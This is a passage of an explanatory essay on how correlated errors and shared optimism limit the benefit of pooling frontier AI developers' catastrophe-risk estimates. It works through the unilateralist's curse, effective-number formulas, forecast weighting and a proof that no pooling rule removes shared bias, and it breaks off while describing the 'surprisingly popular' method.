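# How correlated errors and shared bias limit the gain from pooling AI developers' risk estimates

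## Why pool developers' risk estimates, and three kinds of error in them

Pooling means combining several estimates of the same quantity into one, using a pooling rule such as a mean, a median or a vote. Pooling often improves on a single estimate because when one person guesses too high and another too low, their errors partly offset each other.

AI developers (also called labs) are companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their day. Each could take a risky step on its own, such as training or releasing a more powerful model. A developer's risk estimate is its stated judgement of how likely the step is to lead to catastrophe, given as a probability or a graded level such as "low". If developers combined their estimates before any of them acted, one company's misjudgement would be less likely to decide the matter for everyone. How much safer that would make the decision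 depends on what kinds of mistakes the companies make, and especially on whether they make the same ones.

### The most optimistic developer moves first

The case for pooling starts from the number of companies that can act. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes another passage of that essay, where Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose five such companies are weighing an irreversible step. Four judge it too dangerous, but the fifth thinks the risk is small and goes ahead, so the caution of the other four protects no one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes AI development this way, with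 "the least cautious actor determining the outcome".

Three Oxford researchers named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). A revised version appeared in a journal as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but it took only one person who thought rabbits harmless. The animals went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

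In their model, each of *N* agents can undertake an initiative whose true value to the world is *V*\*. Each agent wants to act only if *V*\* is positive, but sees only *V*\* plus an error *d*, drawn independently for each agent from a distribution centred on zero. An agent acts if this sum is above zero. The errors have cumulative distribution function *F*, so *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. When *V*\* is negative, a single agent wrongly acts with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), and at least one of the *N* agents wrongly acts with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

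Suppose five agents estimate the value of a harmful initiative with *V*\* = −1, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. An agent acts wrongly only if its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so at least one acts wrongly about 58% of the time. If the five instead averaged their estimates and acted only on a positive average, they would act wrongly about 1% of the time. With a majority vote, they would do so about 3% of the time.

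The trouble in this model comes entirely from letting the highest estimate trigger the act, since nobody is reckless, selfish or inclined towards action. The highest of five such estimates is on average about 1.16 above the truth. Bostrom and colleagues call this effect the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a majority of fairly competent, independent voters is usually right.

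The value of training a model is roughly its benefit minus the probability of catastrophe times the loss. If developers agree about the benefit and the loss, they can differ only over the probability, and the developer with the lowest risk estimate is the one that finds training worthwhile.

This matters less outside the model when other safeguards can catch a mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but pointed out that society often has such safeguards. A chemist who sends a doubtful drug candidate on to the next stage does little harm, since later trials are meant to catch side effects. Armstrong thought the curse was most serious for small chances of extreme harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and gave future AI as an example of all three.

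### What the cure takes for granted

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The agents can share their data and reasoning until they agree, or at least act on a joint estimate. If they cannot communicate, each can demand a margin of safety, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their own valuation. Under one set of assumptions about the spread of true values and errors, the best policy is for each agent to act only when its own estimate exceeds 0.54 with two agents, or 1 with four. The agents can also keep their private opinions but act on the group's decision, for instance a majority vote.

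All of these work well in the five-agent model, where the errors are independent and centred on zero. A note in the 2013 working paper says that real agents are likely to have "non-independent information", which would make the safety margin far more complicated to calculate. The paper makes a stronger claim for voting, which is that a majority vote will tend to reduce systematic bias in the group "provided that individual biases are at least partially independent of one another". The published version includes the same sentence.

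That condition matters a great deal. Suppose five developers have biases of +2, +1, +1, +1 and 0 in the model's units. These biases are partly independent, and the average is less biased than the most biased developer, but its bias is still +1. Pooling has removed the differences between the biases and left what they have in common.

The working paper mentions shared optimism only in a footnote. If a typical estimate runs too high, "for instance due to optimism bias", even a single agent may well act when it should not, but the footnote describes this as "unrelated to the curse". That is fair as a matter of definition, because the curse is the extra danger that arises when the most hopeful of several agents decides, while shared optimism would be dangerous even with only one agent. Pooling estimates to counter the curse therefore does not correct shared optimism, so it is not a general safeguard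 against bad risk estimates.

The same five agents and the same harmful initiative show how much turns on these assumptions. The table varies only the kind of error.

| Errors of the five agents | One given agent would act | At least one of five acts | The average favours acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, centred on zero | 16% | 58% | 1% |
| Identical for all five, centred on zero | 16% | 16% | 16% |
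| Independent, plus a shared optimism of 1 | 50% | 97% | 50% |

When all five agents make the identical error, there is no curse, because no agent is more hopeful than the rest. Pooling doesn't help either, because the group is exactly as reliable as one member. When the agents share an optimism of 1, pooling still helps a great deal compared with letting any one of them act alone, but the group has an even chance of going ahead with a plainly harmful initiative. Adding fifty more agents with the same optimism would not lower that chance.

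The model also assumes that every agent cares only about the common good, but developers have their own interests. Anthropic, in remarks reported by Quartz (2026), called the incentive to break a joint pause quietly "enormous, because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Such an incentive can do harm in two ways. It may bias the estimate, so that a company that gains from proceeding comes to believe that proceeding is safe. Or it may leave the estimate unchanged but affect what the company does with it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the second case. Two rivals each fear that the other will build advanced AI with weaker safeguards. The rival that trusts its own safeguards more is readier to rush in first, and this readiness grows with how bad they think a catastrophe would be. The paper presents this as a formal version of the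 unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. The rivals race because of what they fear from each other, and they would keep racing even if both estimated the risk correctly. Pooling their estimates would therefore not stop the race, because pooling only addresses error.

The model also assumes that the value of the initiative does not depend on who undertakes it. Amodei argues nearly the opposite for AI, saying that the risk depends on how carefully a developer trains its model and tests its safeguards, and on whether it holds back when something looks wrong. If so, a risk estimate of 1% from one company and 5% from another may both be correct, each for its own model, and their average describes neither. A pooled estimate would be meaningful only if developers all judged the same specified step, taken by one named company under stated precautions.

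Even then, developers would need to be able to talk to each other. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint safety testing and information sharing among labs could reduce catastrophic risk, but that fear of US antitrust law may deter them. Amodei (2026) likewise expected in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support. Deferring to a joint verdict is also harder for a company than hearing it. Lawfare quotes an Anthropic essay as saying that the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

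### Three parts of an error

Five friends plan a drive to the coast, and each guesses how long it will take. One has forgotten where the motorway ends, and another always rounds up. Unrelated errors like these are called idiosyncratic noise, and averaging the five guesses cancels most of them.

All five also checked the same traffic app, which did not yet show an accident on the route. That pushes all their guesses, and so the average, too low. On another Saturday the app may show a jam that has already cleared, so everyone guesses too high. Over a summer the app's errors average about zero. This is correlated noise, which the friends share on any one trip but which has no consistent direction across trips.

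All five also want to go, and none of them allows time for loading the car or for a stop along the way. Their guesses are too low on this trip and on every other, which makes the error a shared bias. When the quantity is a risk and the bias is towards underestimating it, the bias is called shared optimism. Armstrong's article gives a real example of how shared optimism might survive a review. When critics challenged researchers who were making flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, Armstrong writes, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviews by colleagues "with closely aligned priorities". A second opinion from someone who wants the same answer can catch careless mistakes but does little to detect bias caused by wanting that answer.

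The error of estimator *i* on question *q* is *b* + *c*_q + *u*_iq. The shared bias *b* is the same for every estimator and every question. The correlated noise *c*_q changes with the question but not with the estimator, and the idiosyncratic noise *u*_iq changes with both. If the estimators have different biases, *b* is their average.

Percentage points are a poor unit for errors in risk estimates, because an error of one point hardly matters to an estimate of 50% but doubles an estimate of 1%. Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50% and negative for anything less likely. A probability of 1% has log-odds of ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.60. One unit higher, at −3.60, the probability is 2.7%. If developers were all too optimistic by one unit and made no other error, they would all report 1% when the true risk was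 2.7%.

### When agreement is one source repeated

If the five friends all say two hours, they may all be repeating the app's estimate, in which case their agreement confirms nothing. The same worry came up in response to Hornbein (2020), *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, which argued that many historical advances came from individuals who acted without the approval of those around them. One reader of the post objected to counting heads. Suppose 90% of a population follows one religion and takes its opinion on some topic from a single Guru Z. The remaining 10% follow many different gurus, who all happen to agree that Guru Z is wrong. An action that Guru Z favours would easily win a simple vote, even though the majority's view may rest on one independent judgement and the minority's on many.

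Pooling is still useful despite this objection, but its value depends on how many separate routes led to the estimates, which is the idea behind an effective number of estimates. This complicates the first remedy, sharing data and reasoning, because discussion can improve each developer's estimate but also make the estimates more alike, so that their later agreement is weaker evidence. The reader's answer was to separate thinking from acting, so that people build their own models of the world and then rely on many models together for important choices. Bostrom and colleagues have a similar slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Developers following this approach would write down their risk estimates before seeing anyone else's. That guards against copying, but it can't remove the influence of what the companies already had in common, such as the same published research, the same tests,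 or the same reasons to want a low number.

### Why a single question cannot separate correlated noise from bias

Before the friends set off, they can see only how far their guesses differ, which reflects only the idiosyncratic noise. Even if all five guesses are within ten minutes of each other, the friends could arrive on time or two hours late.

Suppose they arrive 40 minutes later than their average guess. They now know the size of the common error, give or take any individual errors that didn't average out, but not how much of it came from the app and how much from their shared bias. The app may have been 40 minutes off that morning and the friends unbiased, or the app may have been right and the friends may always guess 40 minutes too low. Every split in between fits equally well, because one observation can't determine two unknowns. Asking more friends doesn't help if they use the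 same app and want the same day out.

More trips do help. Suppose the app's errors are typically about 30 minutes either way. Over sixteen trips, their average will typically be within 7 or 8 minutes of zero, so a standing shortfall of 20 minutes would show up clearly. The friends could then add 20 minutes to every future guess. They need the record of past trips to find this correction, because today's five guesses can't reveal it however they are combined.

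But the trips have to be separate tests. If the app had the same fault all summer, the friends would learn little more from sixteen trips than from one. Bostrom and colleagues made this point in 2013 to defend their argument against the objection that unilateral action in science seems to have paid off too often to be luck. They replied that if the outcomes were correlated, there may have been "in effect" a single bet on the benefits of science, which many people joined and which happened to win.

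A track record is harder to get for catastrophic risk than for car journeys. We can observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. Suppose developers take twenty risky steps, estimate the risk of each at 1%, and nothing goes wrong. If the real risk was 1% each time, the chance of no catastrophe was 82%. If it was 5%, the chance was still 36%. Twenty successes therefore favour the lower figure by little more than two to one, so anyone who strongly suspected shared optimism beforehand would still have reason to suspect it. A catastrophe would be far more informative, but developers can't wait for one to correct their estimates. They can measure their bias on lesser questions that do get answered, such as how fast a capability will improve, but the bias may not be the same size when a company's own next model is at stake.

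## Five developers, one risk number: a worked example

A formula shows how much accuracy developers gain by averaging their risk estimates. It has four inputs: the number of developers, the noise in each estimate, the correlation between their errors, and the size of their shared bias.

### The error of an average

Suppose *n* developers each estimate the log-odds of the same risk. On any one question, developer *i*'s error is *b* + *c* + *u*_i, where *b* is the shared bias, *c* is the correlated noise and *u*_i is the developer's own noise. The developers are equally good, in that the noise in each estimate, *c* + *u*_i, has the same variance σ². Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root σ is the standard deviation. The noise in any two developers' estimates has correlation ρ.

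The correlation determines how σ² divides between the two kinds of noise. Two developers' errors share only *c*, so their covariance is the variance of *c*. Correlation is covariance divided by σ², so *c* has variance ρσ². The remainder, (1 − ρ)σ², is the variance of *u*_i.

Now add the *n* errors and divide by *n*. Since *b* and *c* are the same in every estimate, they come through whole, and the error of the average is *b* + *c* + *ū*, where *ū* is the mean of the developers' own noise. A sum of *n* unrelated terms has *n* times the variance of one term, and dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*². So *ū* has variance (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*. The last step is to square *b* + *c* + *ū* and average the result over many questions. The cross-products vanish, because *c* and *ū* each average zero and are unrelated to each other. What remains is

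mean squared error = *b*² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

The number of developers divides only the idiosyncratic noise term, so adding developers shrinks that term but does not change the bias or the correlated noise. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the correlated part as a "constant price" that adding experts does not reduce.

Each added estimate also helps less than the one before. In the formula, pooling *n* estimates removes a fraction 1 − 1/*n* of the idiosyncratic term, whatever the correlation. Pooling two removes half of it, pooling five removes 80% and pooling ten removes 90%.

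### How many independent estimates five are worth

Leave the bias aside for a moment. If *m* estimates were independent, their average would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the variance of the correlated pool, ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*, and solving for *m* gives the effective number of estimates:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, *m* rises toward a limit of 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of estimators is equivalent to at most ten independent ones. The limit falls to two at a correlation of 0.5 and to about 1.1 at 0.9.

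In this example, a step has a true risk of 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds, and σ = 1. A developer who overestimates by one standard deviation in log-odds would report 12.5%, and one who underestimates by the same amount would report 1.9%. Below, "typical error" means the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the formula above. It is 1 for a single unbiased developer.

If five such developers make independent errors, the typical error of their average is √0.2, or 0.45, so one typical error either side of the truth spans 3.3% to 7.6%. That is clearly narrower than the range for one developer. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and its typical error is 0.77, which widens the range to 2.4% to 10.2%. The five estimates are then equivalent to 1.67 independent ones. Even a thousand estimates with the same correlation would be equivalent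 to slightly less than two.

Now suppose the developers also share an optimism of one unit, so *b* = −1. The table adds this case to the other two.

| Developers in the pool | Typical error, independent | Typical error, ρ = 0.5 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 | Typical error, ρ = 0.5 and *b* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.29 |
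| 5 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 1.82 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 1.22 |

With the shared optimism included, one developer's typical error is 1.41. Pooling five developers reduces it to 1.26, and pooling an unlimited number would reduce it to 1.22. The pooled estimate centres on 1.9% when the truth is 5%. The five-developer pool's mean squared error is 1.6, of which 1.0 comes from the bias, 0.5 from the correlated noise and 0.1 from the developers' individual mistakes. Adding more developers can reduce only the part from individual mistakes, which is a sixteenth of the total.

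Reducing the bias lowers the error much more. A single developer with half the optimism (*b* = −0.5) has a typical error of 1.12, which is lower than the error of a pool of any size in which everyone has the full optimism.

Pooling optimistic developers' estimates also makes the result more likely to be too low, even though it is closer to the truth than a typical developer's estimate. If the noise is normally distributed, one optimistic developer underestimates the risk 84% of the time. The average of five does so 90% of the time, and the average of an unlimited number does so 92% of the time.

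The correlation of 0.5 is invented, but it isn't extreme. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that Wilson tested studies in which researchers had formally questioned experts, and found correlations between experts of 0.67 or higher in 93% of them. At 0.67, the ceiling falls to 1.5 estimates. The same arithmetic can give an even lower figure for copies of one AI model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found errors so alike that thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers.

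### Clemen and Winkler's limits

The ceiling is an old result. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a decision maker who receives estimates from several sources whose errors may be related. They focused especially on jointly normal errors, which are tractable and which they thought a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. An earlier paper, *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, used the same kind of model to show that the combined judgement is "quite sensitive" to the degree of dependence.

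Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, explain the argument for the case of equally correlated experts. Clemen and Winkler calculated the error variance that remains after a decision maker consults *J* dependent experts, then asked how many independent experts would leave the same variance. The answer is the effective number derived above, with *J* in place of *n*.

Precision here means one divided by the variance. A single estimate has a precision of 1, and five correlated estimates together have a precision of 1.67. Adding more correlated estimates can raise precision only towards a limit of 2, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit. Clemen and Winkler called the upper bounds they obtained for dependent errors "remarkably low".

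They also asked how much the estimates help someone making a decision. Their benchmark was the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better the decision maker would do, on average, by knowing the truth. They found that when sources are dependent, the value of each further source can fall very fast, and even infinitely many sources can leave the decision maker well short of the benchmark.

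Suppose a regulator must approve or reject a project whose true value is normally distributed around zero with variance 1, so without advice the regulator has no reason to prefer either choice. Each adviser's estimate of that value is unbiased, and its error has a standard deviation of 1. One adviser provides 71% of the value of perfect information, which is most of the benefit available from any number of advisers. Five advisers with independent errors provide 91%, and with enough of them the regulator gets close to 100%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five advisers provide 79%, and no number of them provides more than 82%.

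### What agreement is worth as evidence

The example treats each developer's figure as a noisy reading of one true number. But an estimate can also reflect evidence about whether an event will happen, and then the average may be too moderate. If two doctors have different test results that both point to the same disease, they should be more confident together than either is alone.

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, built a pooling rule on this idea. The decision maker starts from a base rate, measures in log-odds how far each expert's evidence has moved them from it, and combines the movements. In one example, the base rate is 50% and two slightly overconfident experts say 70% and 80%. The pooled probability is 88%, higher than either estimate, if their evidence is independent, but it falls between the two estimates if the experts' correlation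 is 0.95.

Kahn found that when experts are equally good and equally correlated, their pooled evidence is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) times as strong as one expert's. This factor is again the effective number of estimates, with the same ceiling of 1/ρ, but a wrong guess about the correlation distorts the result far more in this kind of pooling.

Suppose the base rate for a catastrophe is 5%, and five well-calibrated developers each report a risk of 1%. If they had independent evidence, the pooled risk would be about 0.0014%, or one in 73,000. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 0.34%, or roughly one in 300. If all five had read the same report and nothing else, it would remain 1%. An analyst who assumed independence when the correlation was 0.5 would understate the risk by a factor of more than 200.

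Kahn used simulated forecasts from ten experts, with correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, to test the danger of assuming independence. The rule that assumed independence did as well as the full model when the correlation was zero, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. A plain average of the probabilities did worse than the full model at low correlations and about equally well at 0.5. This is one reason to use a simple average for developers, since their evidence overlaps and nobody knows how correlated their estimates are.

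### When the estimators differ

Real developers will not all be equally accurate or equally correlated. If they are equally accurate but some pairs are more correlated than others, the formula for a simple average still works, with ρ as the mean correlation over all pairs. The general case has no formula this simple. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that *m* dependent experts are worth *k* independent ones, where *k* is at most *m*, but that in some cases one can only put bounds on *k*.

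Uneven correlation matters when choosing whom to ask. Hogarth (1978) studied how many experts a decision maker should consult, using a formula that Broomell and Budescu show to be essentially equivalent to Clemen and Winkler's. The formula gives the validity of a group's average estimate, meaning its correlation with the true values. This equals a typical member's validity multiplied by the square root of *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*r*), where *J* is the number of experts and *r* is the mean correlation between their estimates. Hogarth concluded that adding an expert who lowers the group's mean correlation helps more than adding the one with the highest individual validity.

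Applying Hogarth's *r* to the developers requires caution because it measures correlation between estimates, whereas ρ measures correlation between errors. Two excellent forecasters will give similar answers across many questions because both are close to the truth, so a high *r* does not prove that they make the same mistakes.

Suppose four unbiased developers each have σ = 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of their estimates has a typical error of 0.79, and adding any number of similar developers cannot bring it below 0.71. Adding one equally accurate outsider, whose errors are unrelated to theirs, brings it to 0.66. Even an outsider with σ = 1.5 would bring it to 0.70, so a less expert assessor who works from different evidence can reduce the error more than any number of additional assessors like the first four.

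If the decision maker knows how accurate and how correlated the estimators are, equal weights are no longer the best choice. The sensible first thought is to give the better estimator a larger share, but sometimes the optimal weight on the worse one is below zero. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain when this happens. For two unbiased forecasts with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the weight on the first that minimises the variance of the combination is

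*w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the second receives 1 − *w*. The denominator is positive except in the degenerate case where the two errors are identical, so the sign depends on the numerator. If the first forecast is the noisier of the two, its weight turns negative once ρ exceeds σ₂/σ₁.

Suppose developer A has σ = 1, developer B has σ = 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are then 4/3 on A and −1/3 on B. If A reports 3% and B reports 1%, the combined estimate is about 3.7%, which is higher than both. This happens because B tends to miss in the same direction as A, but by more. When B's estimate is below A's, both are most likely too low, and we can estimate by how much from the gap between them.

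The optimal combination of A and B has a typical error of 0.89, compared with 1 for A alone and 1.43 for a simple average of the two. The simple average is therefore worse than ignoring B, which shows how much simple averaging depends on the estimates being of roughly similar quality.

The negative weight corrects for noise that is correlated in a known way, but it doesn't remove the developers' shared bias. Because the weights add up to one, a bias of −1 in both estimates still shifts the combination by −1. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990) pointed out that the optimal formula holds only if the decision maker knows the forecasters' variances and covariances, which in practice usually means estimating them from earlier forecasts.

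Small errors in those estimates can change the best weights substantially. Suppose A has σ = 1 and the correlation is 0.95. If B has σ = 1.1, the best weight on B is −0.375, so a higher estimate from B lowers the pooled number. If B has σ = 1, the two developers get equal weights of 0.5. If B has σ = 0.9, its weight is 1.45 and A's is negative. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* attributes the tendency of weights adjusted for accuracy and dependence to perform poorly in practice to this kind of instability.

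When a long record exists, it can be used to limit extreme weights. Radchenko and colleagues tuned a limit on how negative a weight may become and tested it on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Compared with equal weights, their method could improve unemployment forecasts by over a fifth, economic growth forecasts by as much as a fifth, and inflation forecasts by over a tenth. Statisticians publish these quantities regularly, so past errors can inform the next set of weights. Catastrophic risk has no such record, so a simple average of the developers' estimates is probably the safer default, unless there is strong independent evidence that one developer is much less accurate than the rest.

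### The best case for pooling

Despite these limits, averaging is guaranteed not to make matters worse for someone who would otherwise pick a developer at random. This guarantee requires no assumption about independence, bias or the distribution of errors.

Write *x*_i for developer *i*'s estimate, *x̄* for the average and *t* for the truth. Each developer's error splits into two parts:

*x*_i − *t* = (*x*_i − *x̄*) + (*x̄* − *t*)

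Square both sides and average over the developers. The cross-product disappears, because the distances from the average always add up to zero. Rearranging gives

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Since the spread cannot be negative, the average never has a larger squared error than a randomly chosen member has on average, and it does strictly better whenever the members disagree at all.

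Suppose five developers report risks of 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and the true risk is 5%. In log-odds, their average squared error is 1.10 and the variance of their estimates is 0.25. The squared error of the pooled average is the difference, 0.85, and that average corresponds to a risk of about 2%. Pooling helped even though every developer was too optimistic. The developers who said 3% and 4% were closer to the truth than the pooled estimate, but a decision maker who didn't know whom to trust could not have identified them.

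This guarantee is relative. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) calls a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgements has a lower expected squared error than the judgement of a randomly chosen member. A group can meet that standard and still be badly wrong, as these five developers are.

The guarantee is also limited to squared error and does not extend to every decision based on the pool. Suppose a rule permits training if the estimated risk is below 4%. The true risk is again 5%, so the right decision is to refuse. Three developers report 1% and two report 10%. Using the estimate of a developer picked at random would lead to the right decision 40% of the time. Averaging in log-odds gives 2.6%, so the rule would always wrongly permit training, even though pooling cuts the squared error from 1.86 to 0.48.

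When the estimates are close together, the guaranteed gain from pooling is small. Suppose the five developers report 1.6%, 1.8%, 1.9%, 2.0% and 2.2%. The variance of these estimates in log-odds is 0.012, which is exactly how much squared error pooling can remove. If the true risk is 1.9%, the developers' average squared error is only 0.012, so pooling removes nearly all of it. If the true risk is 5%, pooling reduces the squared error from 1.022 to 1.011, a gain of about 1%.

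A decision maker can calculate the spread, and so the gain, before anyone learns the truth, but cannot tell from the spread how much error is left in the average. In the main example, with five developers and a correlation of 0.5, the expected spread is 0.4 whether or not they share a bias. Pooling reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0.6 if they have no shared bias, and from 2 to 1.6 if they share an optimistic bias of one unit.

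## Why no pooling formula removes a bias that every estimator shares

No pooling formula, however elaborate, can remove a bias that all the estimators share if the estimates are its only input, because the estimates alone are not enough to tell how much of their common level is truth and how much is bias. An average keeps the whole of the shared bias. A median ignores outliers and a weighted mean can favour the better estimators, but neither can remove a bias that every estimator has.

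### Two situations that produce the same reports

Write *t* for the true log-odds of catastrophe. Developer *i* reports

*x*_i = *t* + *b* + *e*_i

where *b* is the shared bias and *e*_i is all the noise in that developer's report. Assume that the noise follows the same distribution whatever *t* and *b* are. The truth and the bias then affect the reports only through their sum.

Suppose the true risk is 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds, and the developers share an optimistic bias that lowers their estimates by one log-odds unit. Their reports scatter around −3.94, which is a risk of 1.9%. Now suppose the true risk is 1.9% and the developers have no bias. Their reports again scatter around −3.94, with the same noise. Any set of five reports is equally probable in both cases.

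A pooling formula computes one number from the reports alone. Because the reports have the same distribution in both situations, the formula's results do too. If they centre on 5% when the truth is 5%, they also centre on 5% when the truth is 1.9%. The same holds for a bias of any size, because raising the truth *t* by *k* and lowering the shared bias *b* by *k* leaves the reports unchanged. So no formula can be right on average for every possible value of the bias.

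The argument also implies a minimum error. The two possible true values are one unit apart, so a formula that centres on one of them is off by a full unit when the other is correct. A formula that centres halfway between them, at 3.1%, is off by half a unit either way. Any formula has a mean squared error of at least 0.25 in at least one of the two situations, even with a million developers.

Asking the developers about more risks does not help us measure their shared bias unless someone learns the true values. If they estimate a hundred different risks with the same bias, we can add any number *k* to all hundred true values, subtract it from the bias, and get the same reports. The problem remains if the developers have different biases. A long series of reports might show that one company's figures run half a unit below another's, but not how far either company is from the truth.

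An analyst could get around the proof in two ways, both of which require outside knowledge. First, if developers disagreed more when they were more biased, the spread of their reports could help reveal the bias, but only after the analyst had learned from cases with known answers how the two are related. Second, an analyst with good independent reasons to think the risk is near 5% could infer from reports of 1.9% that the developers are optimistic, though the correction would then come from the analyst's own estimate of the risk.

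### Most formulas stay within the range of the reports

The mean of a set of reports always lies between the lowest and the highest. So do the median, a weighted mean without negative weights, and a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme reports before averaging. If every report is below the truth, the pooled estimate is too.

Suppose again that five developers report 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 3% and 4% when the true risk is 5%. The median is 2%, and a trimmed mean in log-odds that drops the lowest and highest reports is 2.1%. Even a weighted mean that puts all its weight on the highest report gives only 4%.

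With five unbiased developers, normally distributed noise and an error correlation of 0.5, all five reports are too low one time in six. If the developers share an optimistic bias of one standard deviation of the noise, this happens 59% of the time. In the remaining cases, at least one report is high enough, but the reports don't show which one should get the weight.

Some formulas can give a result outside the range of the individual estimates. One method, extremising, moves a pooled probability further from 50%, on the theory that averaging makes a group's forecast too moderate. If optimistic developers' estimates are already too low, extremising would make the pooled estimate worse. For example, doubling the log-odds of a 1.9% estimate lowers it to 0.04%.

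If developers share an optimistic bias, using the highest report moves the estimate in the right direction. With five developers and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the highest report is on average 0.82 units above the level around which the reports scatter, which would offset most of an optimism of one unit. But the 0.82 comes entirely from noise. If the developers were unbiased and the true risk was 5%, the same rule would typically give about 11%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the highest report would be only 0.37 units above that level, however optimistic they were. A regulator who fears underestimates more than overestimates might still want this rule as a margin of safety, but the margin would not grow with the bias.

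### How wide the uncertainty should be

An analyst who ignores shared bias will also be too confident in the pooled estimate. Suppose the five developers' estimates average 1.9%, each with a noise standard deviation of 1. An analyst who treats them as independent calculates a standard error of 0.45 and a 95% interval of 0.8% to 4.4%, which excludes the true risk of 5%. If the developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and they share an optimism of one unit, such intervals contain the true risk only 43% of the time. Allowing for the correlation but not the bias raises that share to 75%.

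The analyst can also allow for the bias by treating it as an unknown quantity with mean zero and standard deviation β. Replacing *b*² with β² in the earlier error formula then gives the variance of the pooled estimate. The table shows the resulting 95% intervals around a pooled estimate of 1.9%.

| What the analyst allows for | Five developers | Unlimited developers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise only | 0.8% to 4.4% | 1.9% exactly |
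| Noise with ρ = 0.5 | 0.4% to 8.1% | 0.5% to 7.2% |
| Noise with ρ = 0.5 and an unknown bias with β = 1 | 0.2% to 19% | 0.2% to 18% |

An analyst who assumes that developers' errors are independent will grow more confident in a biased estimate as more developers are added. Once the analyst allows for the shared bias, going from five developers to an unlimited number hardly narrows the interval around the pooled estimate.

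The wide interval also changes the risk that a decision maker should act on. On the probability scale, it extends about 16 percentage points above the central estimate but less than two below it. The long upper tail raises the mean probability, which is the figure a decision maker needs to compare expected losses. For an analyst who starts with no view of the risk and can consult unlimited developers, the mean rises from about 2.4% with correlated noise alone to 3.6% when the unknown bias is included, even though that bias could run in either direction.

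The reports contain no information about the value of β or about whether the bias is as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, so both assumptions have to come from judgement. An analyst who thinks optimism more likely might centre the bias on −0.5, which would move the middle of the interval from 1.9% to 3.1%. That may well be sensible, but it is a judgement about AI companies, and another analyst with the same five numbers could choose differently.

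### Asking each estimator what the others will say

Some methods seem to get around the proof by asking each person a second question. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they thought others would answer. Most said yes, because they knew Philadelphia as a large and historic city in the state. A minority said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered, so "no" got more votes than people had predicted. The "surprisingly popular" method picks whichever answer gets more votes than predicted, which in this case was the correct one.

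To see why this can work, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these two figures but not which case is real, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote is 60%, which is below the average prediction.

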